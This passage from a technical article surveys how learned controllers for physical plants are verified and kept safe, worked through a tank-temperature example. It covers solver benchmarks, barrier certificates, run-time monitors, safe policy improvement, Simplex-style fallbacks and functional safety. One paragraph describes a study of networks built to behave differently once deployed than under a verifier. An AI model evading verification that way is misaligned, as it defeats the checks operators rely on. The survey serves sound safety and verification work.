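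Other benchmarks remain difficult. The best tool settled 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, which were chosen partly because an earlier run had failed to finish them. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of a set of traffic-sign classifiers, although one tool refuted 36.

Solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool made 955 of these errors, which its author blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made one error, and the runner-up made none. A team at Stony Brook University wrote the runner-up in two months with an AI coding assistant.

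These counts may be too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they discover a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark tests for false claims with counterexamples deliberately hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The organisers eventually want each solver to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer has good reason to run a second, independently written solver before relying on a claimed proof.

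### Reachable sets of the closed loop

A controller can satisfy a property in isolation and still perform badly in the loop, because its actions determine the states it sees next. Reachability analysis therefore examines the controller and the plant together. It starts with a set of possible states and computes a set containing every action the network could choose in those states. It then computes a set containing every state the plant could reach before the next control step, and repeats the calculation from there. If the computed sets of states never overlap the forbidden region, the modelled plant never enters it. If they do overlap, the controller may be unsafe, or the sets may just be larger than necessary.

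In the tank example, the bounds loosen quickly because each step starts from the overestimated range of the step before. From a start between 6 and 6.5 degrees, the highest temperatures the tank can actually reach over the next four minutes are 6.75, 6.88, 6.94 and 6.97. Interval arithmetic, applied each minute, gives 7.05, 8.14, 9.45 and 10.89. By the fourth minute it can't rule out a breach of the limit, even though the tank never passes 7 degrees. Better tools use representations that preserve the relations between variables, such as zonotopes (symmetric bodies with flat faces) or Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval attached).

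*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. The table gives a selection.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Bring a drone to a set height | 12 | 50 | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only from a start range one hundredth as wide |
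| Hold a double pendulum within limits | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds and JuliaReach 14 minutes; CORA could not settle it |
| Dock a spacecraft under a speed limit | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full start range |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it only from start ranges 40% as wide |

The proof for the pole covers less than 3% of the original start region, because the range was reduced for all four variables. In the docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew without control. An engineer relying on simulation alone might have concluded that the controller was safe, and it may well be, but nobody has proved it.

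All the controllers had fewer than a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs. The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the list of solved ones hardly changed, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The tank's ten-hour batch has 600 control steps, compared with 500 for the pole, and a distillation column has hundreds of state variables, compared with 12 for the drone. A plant that naturally settles would be easier to analyse than a balancing pole, because its own behaviour shrinks the set of possible states. Even so, these results fall far short of a proof for a full-sized column.

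The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In a task where a robot must avoid an obstacle, one controller was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and a second was trained on whole sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the first but only 25 for the second. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

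The tools also found real faults. Three of them showed that a controller for a simulated aircraft broke its specification. In a collision-avoidance benchmark related to ACAS Xu, the networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot has some freedom in how hard to respond. If the pilot always chose the middle response, the aircraft stayed clear of each other for two of the four initial climb rates. Only one of those two cases remained safe when the pilot always chose the response that brought the aircraft closest together. The safety of the advice therefore depended on how the pilot carried it out, which an analysis of the networks alone would not have revealed.

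How often a controller updates its action can also change the result. Three tools proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds brings a single pendulum into its target range in time. Another tool, immrax, which can only model continuous updates, found that the same controller fails with continuous updates. An engineer who changes the update rate of a verified controller needs a new proof, even if the network stays the same.

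### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A reachable set usually covers a fixed period, such as five seconds of flight. To cover all future time, engineers look for a function of the state whose behaviour lets them prove the plant stays safe without computing its future states.

A Lyapunov function plays the part of energy. It is zero at the point where the plant should come to rest, positive everywhere else in a region, and smaller after every step. Without disturbances, the tank's learned rule gives

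x(next) − 6 = 0.5(x − 6)

for temperatures between 5 and 7. The function V = (x − 6)² therefore falls to a quarter of its value each minute, and the tank settles at 6 degrees. That is a proof of stability, but at the wrong temperature, since the operators want the tank at its setpoint of zero. The rule respects the limit and is still a poor controller.

A barrier certificate deals with limits alone. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) use a function B that meets three conditions:

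1. B ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
2. B > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B = 0, B is falling as the plant moves.

A plant that starts where B is negative or zero can't reach an unsafe state, because it would have to cross B = 0 upwards. For the tank, B = x − 7 works. Since the tank moves in one-minute steps, the third condition requires that B never go from zero or below to above zero in one step, which the earlier proof established. The control barrier function used in a safety filter is similar but has the opposite sign, and it restricts the choice of action, whereas a certificate concerns a controller that is already fixed.

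Finding B by hand is hard for most plants, so Zhao and colleagues train two networks together, one to control the plant and one to serve as B. Training penalises each sampled state that violates any of the three conditions and continues until no violations remain. In their main example, a car must follow a straight path. The controller has five hidden neurons, the network for B has ten, and the samples form a grid of 65,536 states. Because the grid leaves gaps between samples, a solver must then check the conditions over the whole region. Zhao and colleagues found that controllers trained this way usually respected the limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability, so they changed the training to compensate.

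The 2026 competition showed why the final check matters. One of its benchmarks contained 12 learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and six of the certificates were false. The designers had included both roughly trained and fine-tuned certificates, so some failures were expected. Three tools proved or disproved all 12.

On another benchmark, α,β-CROWN and the runner-up settled all 80 questions about the stability of a drone's controller, while no other tool settled more than nine. The designers had made the problem manageable by replacing the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. The 68 successful proofs are therefore about that network, and they apply to the drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

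### Theorem provers and run-time monitors

The methods so far work with fixed numbers, but a theorem prover can work with symbols, so one proof covers a whole family of plants. KeYmaera X, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, handles hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions such as opening a valve. A person usually has to guide the proof, especially by suggesting the set of states in which the plant should stay.

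For the tank, let a be the self-heating factor, U the maximum cooling and W the worst disturbance. A few lines of algebra show that, for any a above 1, full cooling keeps the tank at or below

(U − W)/(a − 1)

if it starts there. With a = 1.1, U = 1.2 and W = 0.5, this is 7 degrees. An engineer who fits a stronger cooling pump can put in the new number without repeating the proof.

The proof can also show that any cooling above a stated minimum keeps the tank in range. Like the safety filter, it then covers any network, including a retrained one, whereas a proof about a network's own weights no longer applies once the weights change. But every action must be checked against the minimum while the plant is running.

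ModelPlex, a companion method to KeYmaera X, derives such checks from the model in the proof. It also produces checks on the plant itself, which compare each new measurement with what the model allows. In the tank, rearranging the equation gives the disturbance that must have occurred during the last minute:

w = x(next) − 1.1x + u

Suppose the tank was at 6 degrees, the cooling was 0.6 and the new reading is 6.7. That means the disturbance was 0.7, which is outside the assumed range. The tank is still below 7 degrees, but the proof no longer applies, so the monitor can hand control to a fallback.

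By then the fallback may be too late. If the disturbance stays at 0.7, the tank passes 10 degrees in the twelfth minute even under full cooling, so only a separate shutdown could prevent the breach. Sensor error makes detection harder. If the thermometer can be off by 0.2 degrees, the calculated disturbance can be off by 0.42. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm would then have to accept values up to 0.92, so it would have missed the disturbance of 0.7.

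Krasowski and colleagues require a model to cover every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including any the engineers don't know about. A monitor can't show in advance that a model does this, but it can detect when the plant is behaving in a way the model doesn't cover, which is much better than continuing to trust a proof that no longer applies.

### The arithmetic in the deployed controller

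Most proofs treat the controller's calculations as exact. But the computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers and rounds at every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result.

The tank's proof leaves no margin for rounding error, because its bound at 7 degrees is exactly 7. Suppose rounding reduces the required cooling from 1.2 to 1.1999999. The worst disturbance then takes the tank to 7.0000001 degrees, just outside the safe set. If that disturbance continued, the excess would grow by 10% a minute, and the tank would pass 10 degrees after about three hours of full cooling.

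Adding a small margin to the rule solves the problem. If the rule adds 0.1 to the formula for the cooling and keeps the same limits of 0 and 1.2, a tank that starts at or below 6.9 degrees will be at or below 6.89 after the next step. This difference of 0.01 degrees is far larger than any plausible rounding error in such a short calculation. It also makes the proof easier, because interval arithmetic now succeeds with pieces 0.05 degrees wide.

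Large networks offer no such simple assurance. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the computer's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. A verifier could approve such a network even though it would behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a network, so the result matters most to a plant that buys its controller from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. The plant should repeat its checks on the hardware and software it will use in operation.

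The verification competition has had a milder form of the same problem. In earlier years, its judges allowed small numerical errors when checking counterexamples, so they could count two tools as correct even when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that answers very close to the boundary can still depend on how the software calculates them.

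### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from controllers to advanced AI in general. In 2024 a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The tank's equation, its limit of 10 degrees and the proof that x stays at or below 7 are a small example. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed.

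Critics object mainly to the world model. An engineer can write an equation for a tank and measure its disturbances, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to an AI system's advice. Supporters reply that the guarantee can be a bound on probability, that engineers can build pessimistic assumptions into the model where knowledge is poor, and that the first uses would be in limited settings such as electricity grids. This reply is strongest for physical plants, where engineers already maintain models and can monitor their accuracy. Even there, the small size of the controllers in the closed-loop competition suggests that scale will be a problem.

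## Safety as doing no worse than a trusted controller

A safety filter or a proof needs a written limit and a model of the plant. Some plants lack one or the other, but most already have a working controller. In a third approach, a learned controller counts as safe if it does no worse than this trusted controller on a stated measure.

### The case for the existing controller

A controller that has run a plant for fifteen years often meets requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose the tank's PID loop opens the cooling valve slowly because a rush of cold water once cracked the lining, and the engineer who retuned the loop has since retired. A learned controller could open the valve faster, stay below 10 degrees and satisfy the written specification, but crack the lining again. A controller that departs from the old loop only where the records strongly support a change will probably keep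 opening the valve slowly, even if nobody remembers why.

The owner, the insurer and the regulator have also accepted the old loop's record. If they tolerate the tank's current risk, they do not need to debate again what risk is tolerable when a replacement adds none.

Finally, engineers may have only recorded data to work with. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives gas turbines as an example. Where engineers can neither experiment on a running turbine nor simulate it, the algorithm must learn from the logs of a conventional controller, which makes it hard to judge the new policy before switching it on. The paper therefore requires the new policy to be, with high probability, at least roughly as good as the controller in the logs.

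Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add that a bad update can do damage for a long time in any system that is slow to correct. This can happen when the same policy runs on many devices, or when its results take years to appear, as in crop management.

### Safe policy improvement

Researchers call the task safe policy improvement. Given a set of recorded data and the old policy, the algorithm must find a new policy such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

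V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ

Here V is the expected return from the starting state, and ζ is the shortfall that the owner will accept. The symbol δ, which was the risk of crossing a limit in a chance constraint, is now the risk that unrepresentative records lead the algorithm to choose a policy that falls short by more than ζ. If the old loop earns an average of £1,000 a batch, ζ is £50 and δ is 0.05, the owner accepts a 5% risk that the algorithm chooses a policy that averages less than £950. The condition applies only to the average, so it restricts rare disasters only as far as they reduce the reward.

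One way to meet the condition is to estimate the new policy's return from the old policy's logs and deploy the new policy only if a cautious lower bound on that estimate is high enough. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this approach, called high-confidence policy improvement. It relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. If the old policy chose some cooling value in 10% of minutes and the new one would choose it in 50%, each recorded minute with that choice multiplies the run's weight by five.

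Importance sampling needs no model of the plant, but it works badly over long runs. A run with ten such minutes has a weight of about ten million, so a single lucky batch can dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

A second method builds a model from the data and allows for its errors. For each state and action, the algorithm estimates the probabilities of the next state and draws a margin around them. Every model within the margins could be the true one. Marek Petrik and colleagues proposed choosing the policy whose advantage over the old one is largest in the worst of these models:

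maximise over policies π: the minimum over models M of [V(π, M) − V(old, M)]

This is the robust baseline regret criterion, where regret means the loss from having switched. Its advantage is that it compares both policies in the same model. Suppose two models of the tank are consistent with the data. In the mild model, the old policy scores 10 and the new policy scores 12. In the harsh model, they score 4 and 5. An engineer who compares the new policy's worst score, 5, with the old policy's best, 10, would reject the new policy even though it is better in both models. The regret criterion accepts it because it gains at least 1 in either model.

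Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard and offered an approximate algorithm. Laroche and colleagues left that algorithm out of their tests because it assumes that the effects of the old policy's actions are known exactly, it is slow, and the safety test it needs failed every time they tried it.

### Copying the old controller where data are scarce

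Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), is simpler. The algorithm counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the old policy did. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those that occur at least N times in that state.

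Suppose the tank's temperature range is divided into 50 bands and the controller has four cooling settings: 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. In one band, the old controller chose 0.4 in 60% of minutes, 0.8 in 30%, 0 in 6% and 1.2 in 4%, and only 0.4 and 0.8 have enough data. If 0.8 has the higher estimated return of those two, the new policy chooses it in 90% of minutes and keeps 0 at 6% and 1.2 at 4%. The algorithm then estimates the returns again under the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

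A variant lets the new policy choose a poorly recorded action less often than the old one did, but never more often. In the example, the new policy could drop the setting of 0 entirely if the few records of it showed poor results. This variant lacks the mathematical guarantee, but in Laroche and colleagues' experiments it was safer than the original and usually scored higher.

SPIBB can improve only on a controller that has varied its actions. A proportional rule such as u = 0.3x always gives the same cooling at the same temperature, so its logs contain no alternatives to learn from. Scholl and colleagues had this problem in their tests, so they made their old policy choose at random some of the time. In a real plant, the variation would have to come from operators' interventions, past retunings or deliberate trials, and the method was meant to avoid deliberate trials.

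### What the guarantee costs in data

With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of a SPIBB policy is at most

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and Vmax is the largest size that an expected return can have. The square root limits the error in the estimated probabilities after N visits. The term 2^|S| is there because the limit must hold for every possible group of next states at once. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for errors that accumulate over the planning horizon, which is about 20 steps when γ is 0.95. The full theorem also subtracts whatever gain the new policy shows in the estimated model, so a large enough estimated gain would turn the permitted shortfall into a guaranteed improvement.

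For the tank with 50 bands and four settings, let γ be 0.95 and δ be 0.05. If the owner accepts a shortfall of a tenth of Vmax before any credit for estimated gain, rearranging the formula gives

N = 32 × ln(400 × 2⁵⁰/0.05) / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 56 million

The algorithm needs that many visits to each pair of temperature band and cooling setting that it changes. At one step a minute, the tank would have to spend 106 years in one band at one setting. Extending the horizon to the full ten-hour batch, with Vmax unchanged, would multiply the required number of visits by 900.

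In practice, researchers choose N by trial. On a benchmark of randomly generated problems, also with 50 states and four actions, Scholl and colleagues found that N = 10 worked best. With that value, the formula permits a shortfall of about 236 times Vmax, but no two policies can differ by more than twice Vmax, so the guarantee is empty. Even so, over 10,000 runs, methods that restrict changes to the old policy generally did well when judged by the average of their worst 1% of runs, especially when data were scarce. On a second benchmark, ordinary learning from the same data did so badly by this measure that its curve fell outside the plotted range. An engineer could reasonably prefer SPIBB on this evidence, as long as nobody presents the experimental results as a proven guarantee.

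### The Soft-SPIBB proof and its repair

SPIBB's threshold treats an action with N − 1 records very differently from one with N. Soft-SPIBB, which Kimia Nadjahi and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the threshold with a budget. The new policy may change the probability of any action, but each change costs more when the action's effects are more uncertain:

sum over actions a of e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_old(a|s)| ≤ ε

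Here e(s, a) is the uncertainty about action a in state s, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and ε is the budget for each state. Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that the method was provably safe, and at least two later works repeated the claim.

The proof assumed that uncertainty grows on average by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next, or about 1.05 when γ is 0.95. Scholl and colleagues found a simple case in which this fails. A state has one action, which leads to any of four end states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state, each end state has about 25. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it doubles in a single step. With n end states it grows by a factor of at least √n, so two end states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above about 0.71.

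To check whether the counterexample was a rare case, they also tested the assumption on the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of old policy and data for which the assumption held throughout. This invalidates the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous. In experiments, Soft-SPIBB slightly outperformed the repaired version.

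The repair adds a second condition. In every state, the new policy's choices must look at least as good on average as the old policy's, judged by the returns that actually followed each action in the data. The loss from switching can then be split into two parts. One is the difference in recorded returns, which the new condition prevents from being negative. The other is the error in those recorded returns, which the budget keeps to at most εGmax per step, where Gmax is the largest size a return can have. Adding this up over the horizon gives a shortfall of at most

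εGmax/(1 − γ)

with probability 1 − δ. The proof requires the returns recorded for each pair to be independent of one another. In a plant that runs continuously, two returns measured a minute apart share most of the same future, so an engineer would have to use records that are well separated in time.

Scholl and colleagues measured how strong this guarantee is on a benchmark called Wet Chicken. A boat on a river of 25 squares scores more the closer it stays to a waterfall, much as a reactor might earn more the closer it runs to its limit, but the boat returns to the start if it goes over. The old policy scored 29.5, the best possible policy 43.1 and random paddling 20.7. With Gmax = 40 and ε = 0.01, the permitted shortfall is 8, so the guaranteed score is 21.5, barely better than random paddling.

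Even that guarantee allowed little improvement. With 5,000 recorded steps, the repaired algorithm's worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, almost exactly the old score. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, and a tighter error estimate that accounts for how much the returns vary raised the million-step average to 35.4. An older method, DUIPI, reached 38.0 with a guaranteed score of 37.6, but its guarantee assumes the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and ignores correlations between estimates. At one step per minute, a million steps would take about two years of operation, and this problem is far smaller than controlling most plants.

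This test did not include plain SPIBB. For the same shortfall of 8, its formula requires about 2.1 million visits to a state-action pair before it changes the policy there, so with any realistic amount of data it would have returned the old policy. (Scholl and colleagues give 1.83 million, which corresponds to δ = 0.95, not the 0.05 they state.)

### Tighter bounds since 2022

The term 2^|S| makes SPIBB's data requirement grow in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each step as a series of yes-or-no questions. If the next state could be any of 50 temperature bands, the first question is whether it is the first band, then, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. The probability of a yes-or-no outcome is easier to bound than a distribution over 50 outcomes. The questions appear only in the proof, so the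 algorithm doesn't change.

The logarithm in the formula becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). For the tank, this reduces the requirement from 56 million visits to about 20 million, and a sharper bound on each yes-or-no probability reduces it to about 15 million. The reduction is greater for larger problems. With a thousand states, the new formula lowers the requirement from about 900 million visits to about 28 million. Wienhöft and colleagues still call the numbers infeasible in practice. Even 15 million visits would take the tank 29 years at a single band and setting.

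Knowledge of the plant can reduce the data needed by more than better statistics can. If the tank's valve sticks with the same probability at every temperature, records from all 50 bands can help estimate that probability. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool data this way in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, and in two of their benchmarks this cut the data needed by a factor of more than a hundred. They also discard actions that cannot be the best choice whatever the unknown probabilities are, which cut the data needed by up to a similar factor in other benchmarks.

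With pooling, one bad estimate affects every state that shares it. In the worst runs, performance fell further below the old policy's than it did under ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits reduced the problem. Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses stayed within the permitted shortfall, but the thresholds were so far below what the theory requires for a tight bound that the permitted shortfall was very large.

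These methods all describe the plant with a finite list of states, whereas a real temperature is continuous. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks by keeping each new policy close to the current one, and proves that performance then improves steadily. In tests on 57 Atari games, the method matched or beat strong standard algorithms. But the policy learns by acting in its environment, which the turbine's owner wanted to avoid. For learning from records alone, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for a guarantee as substantial and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

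### The trusted controller as fallback

So far the old controller has served as a baseline. Engineers compare the new policy with it, switch to the new policy, and could then remove the old controller from the plant. The old controller can also stay connected as a fallback that takes over when the learned controller is about to put the plant in an unsafe state. A plant may use one controller for both purposes, but each requires different evidence. Engineers need to know the controller's score to use it as a baseline, but to use it as a fallback they need to know its recovery region, which is the set of states from which it can recover the plant.

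The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the classic arrangement. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simple one that engineers have certified, and a monitor that decides which of them controls the plant. In the tank, it could work like this each minute:

1. The learned controller proposes a cooling value.
2. The monitor calculates the hottest temperature that could follow, 1.1x − u + 0.5.
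3. If that temperature lies in the fallback's recovery region, the learned controller keeps control.
4. If not, the fallback takes over until the tank is well inside the region again.

The fallback can be the old proportional rule, u = 0.3x, with cooling capped at 1.2. Up to 4 degrees, the next temperature is at most 0.8x + 0.5, which is no more than 3.7. Above 4 degrees, the rule gives full cooling, which keeps any tank that starts at or below 7 degrees from rising above 7. The recovery region therefore extends to 7 degrees, the edge of the tank's safe set. The old rule thus provides an absolute guarantee that the temperature under the combined controller never exceeds 10 degrees, however badly the learned controller behaves.

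Suppose the old rule had been half as strong, u = 0.15x, and the disturbance had never exceeded 0.2 while it was in service. A tank that starts at or below 4 degrees would then never go above 4, so the controller would have a perfect record. But if the disturbance stays at 0.5, a tank at 4 degrees passes 10 in the thirty-third minute. That disturbance would eventually push the tank past 10 from any starting temperature, so the controller has no recovery region against the full range of disturbances. A good operating record is therefore not enough for a monitor to rely on a fallback. The fallback gives an absolute guarantee only if someone has established the region from which it can recover.

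### Model predictive shielding

Calculating a recovery region in advance is easy for the tank and often impossible for a plant with many variables. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks recovery during operation, and only for the state the plant is about to enter. Engineers must first establish a small invariant region, which the fallback never leaves once the plant is in it. At every step, the program then does the following:

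1. It simulates the learned action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for up to a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated plant reaches the invariant region without breaking a limit on the way, the program applies the learned action.
4. Otherwise, it applies the fallback's action now.

The plant starts in the invariant region, where the fallback can keep it safe. The program allows a learned action only if the fallback could still recover afterwards, so recovery is always possible. If the simulation takes too long, the program can treat the check as failed and use the fallback, which may reduce performance but not safety.

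For example, suppose the tank's engineers have shown only that the old rule, u = 0.3x, holds any temperature up to 4 degrees. The tank is at 5.5 degrees and the learned controller proposes a cooling of 0.2. In the worst case, the tank reaches 6.35 degrees a minute later, and the old rule would then take 17 minutes to bring it back to 4. A program that simulates 20 minutes ahead allows the action, while one that simulates 10 minutes rejects it and applies full cooling.

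The predictive safety filter also looks ahead, but it searches for any safe plan, which becomes difficult when the plant's equations are nonlinear. Bastani's program is much quicker because it tests only the plan that its fallback controller would follow, but it may reject a safe action because that fallback could not recover, even though another controller could.

Bastani divides the fallback into two parts. One brings the plant towards a resting state, such as a walking robot standing still, and the other holds it there. Only the second needs a proof in advance. The first can be any policy, even a learned one, because the program checks by simulation that it works before relying on it. The learned controller can also take back control before the plant comes to rest, so a running robot may only have to slow down.

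The method assumes that the simulation is exact, with known equations and no random disturbances. The tank example allows for disturbances by simulating the worst one every minute. This covers all milder cases because a tank that starts hotter than another always stays hotter under this rule. In a plant where several variables interact, there may be no single worst disturbance, so a simulated recovery is much weaker evidence that the real plant would recover.

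### A wrapper that needs no model

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes CALF-Wrapper, a program that does not use the simulation. It combines a trained policy with a fallback that is known to bring the system into a goal set and keep it there. It chooses between them using the critic, a network that many learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate future return.

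The program keeps a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step outside the goal set, if the critic's estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount, the program lets the learned policy act and raises the reference to that estimate. Otherwise, it chooses the learned policy with a probability that shrinks over time, and uses the fallback the rest of the time. Inside the goal set, normally only the fallback acts.

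This works because the learned policy gets only a finite number of turns. Suppose the critic's value starts at −100, can never exceed 0, and must rise by 2 for each turn the learned policy takes. That allows at most 50 turns. The learned policy may also get turns at random. If the probability of a random turn starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, the expected number of random turns is also at most 50. After the learned policy's last turn, the fallback controls the system permanently, so if the fallback reaches the goal with probability 0.99, the combined controller does too.

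In four simulated tasks, including an inverted pendulum and an underwater vehicle crossing a contaminated zone, the wrapper reached the goal at the highest possible rate and performed well. But Malaniya and colleagues state that it neither detects nor prevents constraint violations. A wrapped controller could take the tank past 10 degrees on its way to the setpoint. The basic guarantee also doesn't limit how long the system takes to settle, although a stronger assumption about the fallback gives probability bounds on that time.

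The theorem also requires a fallback that succeeds from every starting state, and no such fallback exists for the tank. Above 12 degrees, the liquid heats itself faster than full cooling can remove the heat, even without a disturbance. If the learned policy takes the tank above 12 degrees during one of its turns, no fallback can bring it back.

### Comparing performance within fixed limits

An owner can use both a comparison and a limit. The tank's safety filter can hold the temperature at or below 7 degrees while the owner compares the learned controller with the old loop on energy use and product quality. If the comparison turns out to be wrong, the owner loses money, but the temperature stays within the limit. The comparison must include the filter, because the filter changes some of the learned controller's actions.

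Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove how well a controller can do under both demands while it is still learning about the plant. Their plant follows

x(next) = ax + bu + w

which is the tank's equation with a = 1.1 and b = −1, except that the controller doesn't know a and b exactly. Each step costs more the further x is from zero and the more control the controller uses. The position must stay within its limits for the whole run with high probability, including while the controller learns. If the noise is bounded, the limits can be absolute. With disturbances of at most 0.5, for instance, keeping the expected temperature at or below 9.5 keeps the actual one at or below 10.

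The benchmark is the best controller in a chosen class, designed with full knowledge of a and b, which is a stricter standard than the controller already in place. Regret is the total extra cost over T steps compared with this benchmark. It grows roughly as √T if the noise is spread widely enough, and as T^(2/3) for a wider family of noise distributions. In both cases, the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

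The faster rate matches the best rate possible without a safety limit. Schiffer and Janson explain that when there is enough noise, enforcing the limit makes the controller vary its actions, which teaches it about the plant without any further loss of performance. Earlier studies compared their algorithms with the best safe linear controller, which always sets u in proportion to x. Schiffer and Janson show that this baseline can be much worse than the best safe controller overall.

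The theorems cover plants with one state variable and no limit on the control. With unlimited cooling, a single step could bring the tank back from any temperature, so its safe set would extend to 10 degrees. When cooling is capped at 1.2, the safe set ends at 7 degrees, and a controller that kept the expected temperature at 9.5 could already have let the tank get too hot for even full cooling to keep it safe.

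## Safety as risk reduction by independent protective layers

Engineers who design shutdown systems assume that the normal controller will fail. They estimate how often it will fail, decide how often the owner can tolerate the resulting accident, and install separate equipment to reduce the accident rate to that level. This discipline is called functional safety, and its main standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508.

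In functional safety, safety is a property of the whole installation. The draft third edition of the first part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) tells designers to consider all the protective systems together, including mechanical and hydraulic ones, and the people who run the plant.

Independent protective layers suit learned controllers well because they work without anyone having to explain what the neural network computes. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise, so it also protects the tank from faults unrelated to learning, such as a failed cooling pump. By contrast, the tank's proof holds only while the disturbance stays within 0.5, and a comparison with the old loop is only as reliable as the old loop's record.

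Protective equipment is only the second choice, however. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: first an inherently safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. If the tank's owner diluted the liquid until the reaction was too weak to burst the vessel, no controller could make it burst. Functional safety deals with the hazards that remain when such a design is impossible or too expensive.

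### The hazard study and the tolerable frequency

The work usually starts with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method that the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature, and for each combination they list possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

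For the tank's cooling line, one combination is "no flow". Its causes include a stuck valve, a failed pump and a controller that sets the cooling to zero. If the tank is at 5 degrees and the disturbance is at its worst, the temperature passes 10 degrees in the fifth minute. The team records the controller as one of the causes and doesn't need to know whether the controller's fault would come from a broken wire, a programming error or a reading unlike anything in the training data.

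A HAZOP team normally considers one deviation at a time. This is reasonable when each PID loop moves one valve, but less so when a learned controller moves several actuators. A controller that sets the feed, the cooling and the stirrer could raise the feed and cut the cooling in the same minute. If each setting can be too high, too low or right, there are 26 wrong combinations, and only six of them are single deviations. The team should therefore also examine the worst combinations the controller can command.

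Someone must then decide how rare each accident has to be. In Britain, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below those figures, companies must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Because one worker faces many hazards, a company sets a much lower limit on the frequency of any single accident. Suppose the tank's owner decides that a burst may happen at most once in 20,000 years.

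### Layer-of-protection analysis

A layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) compares this target with the plant as designed. In the simplest case, the only protection is a trip that stops the feed and opens an emergency cooling valve at 10 degrees. Then

accident frequency = demand rate × probability that the trip fails when needed

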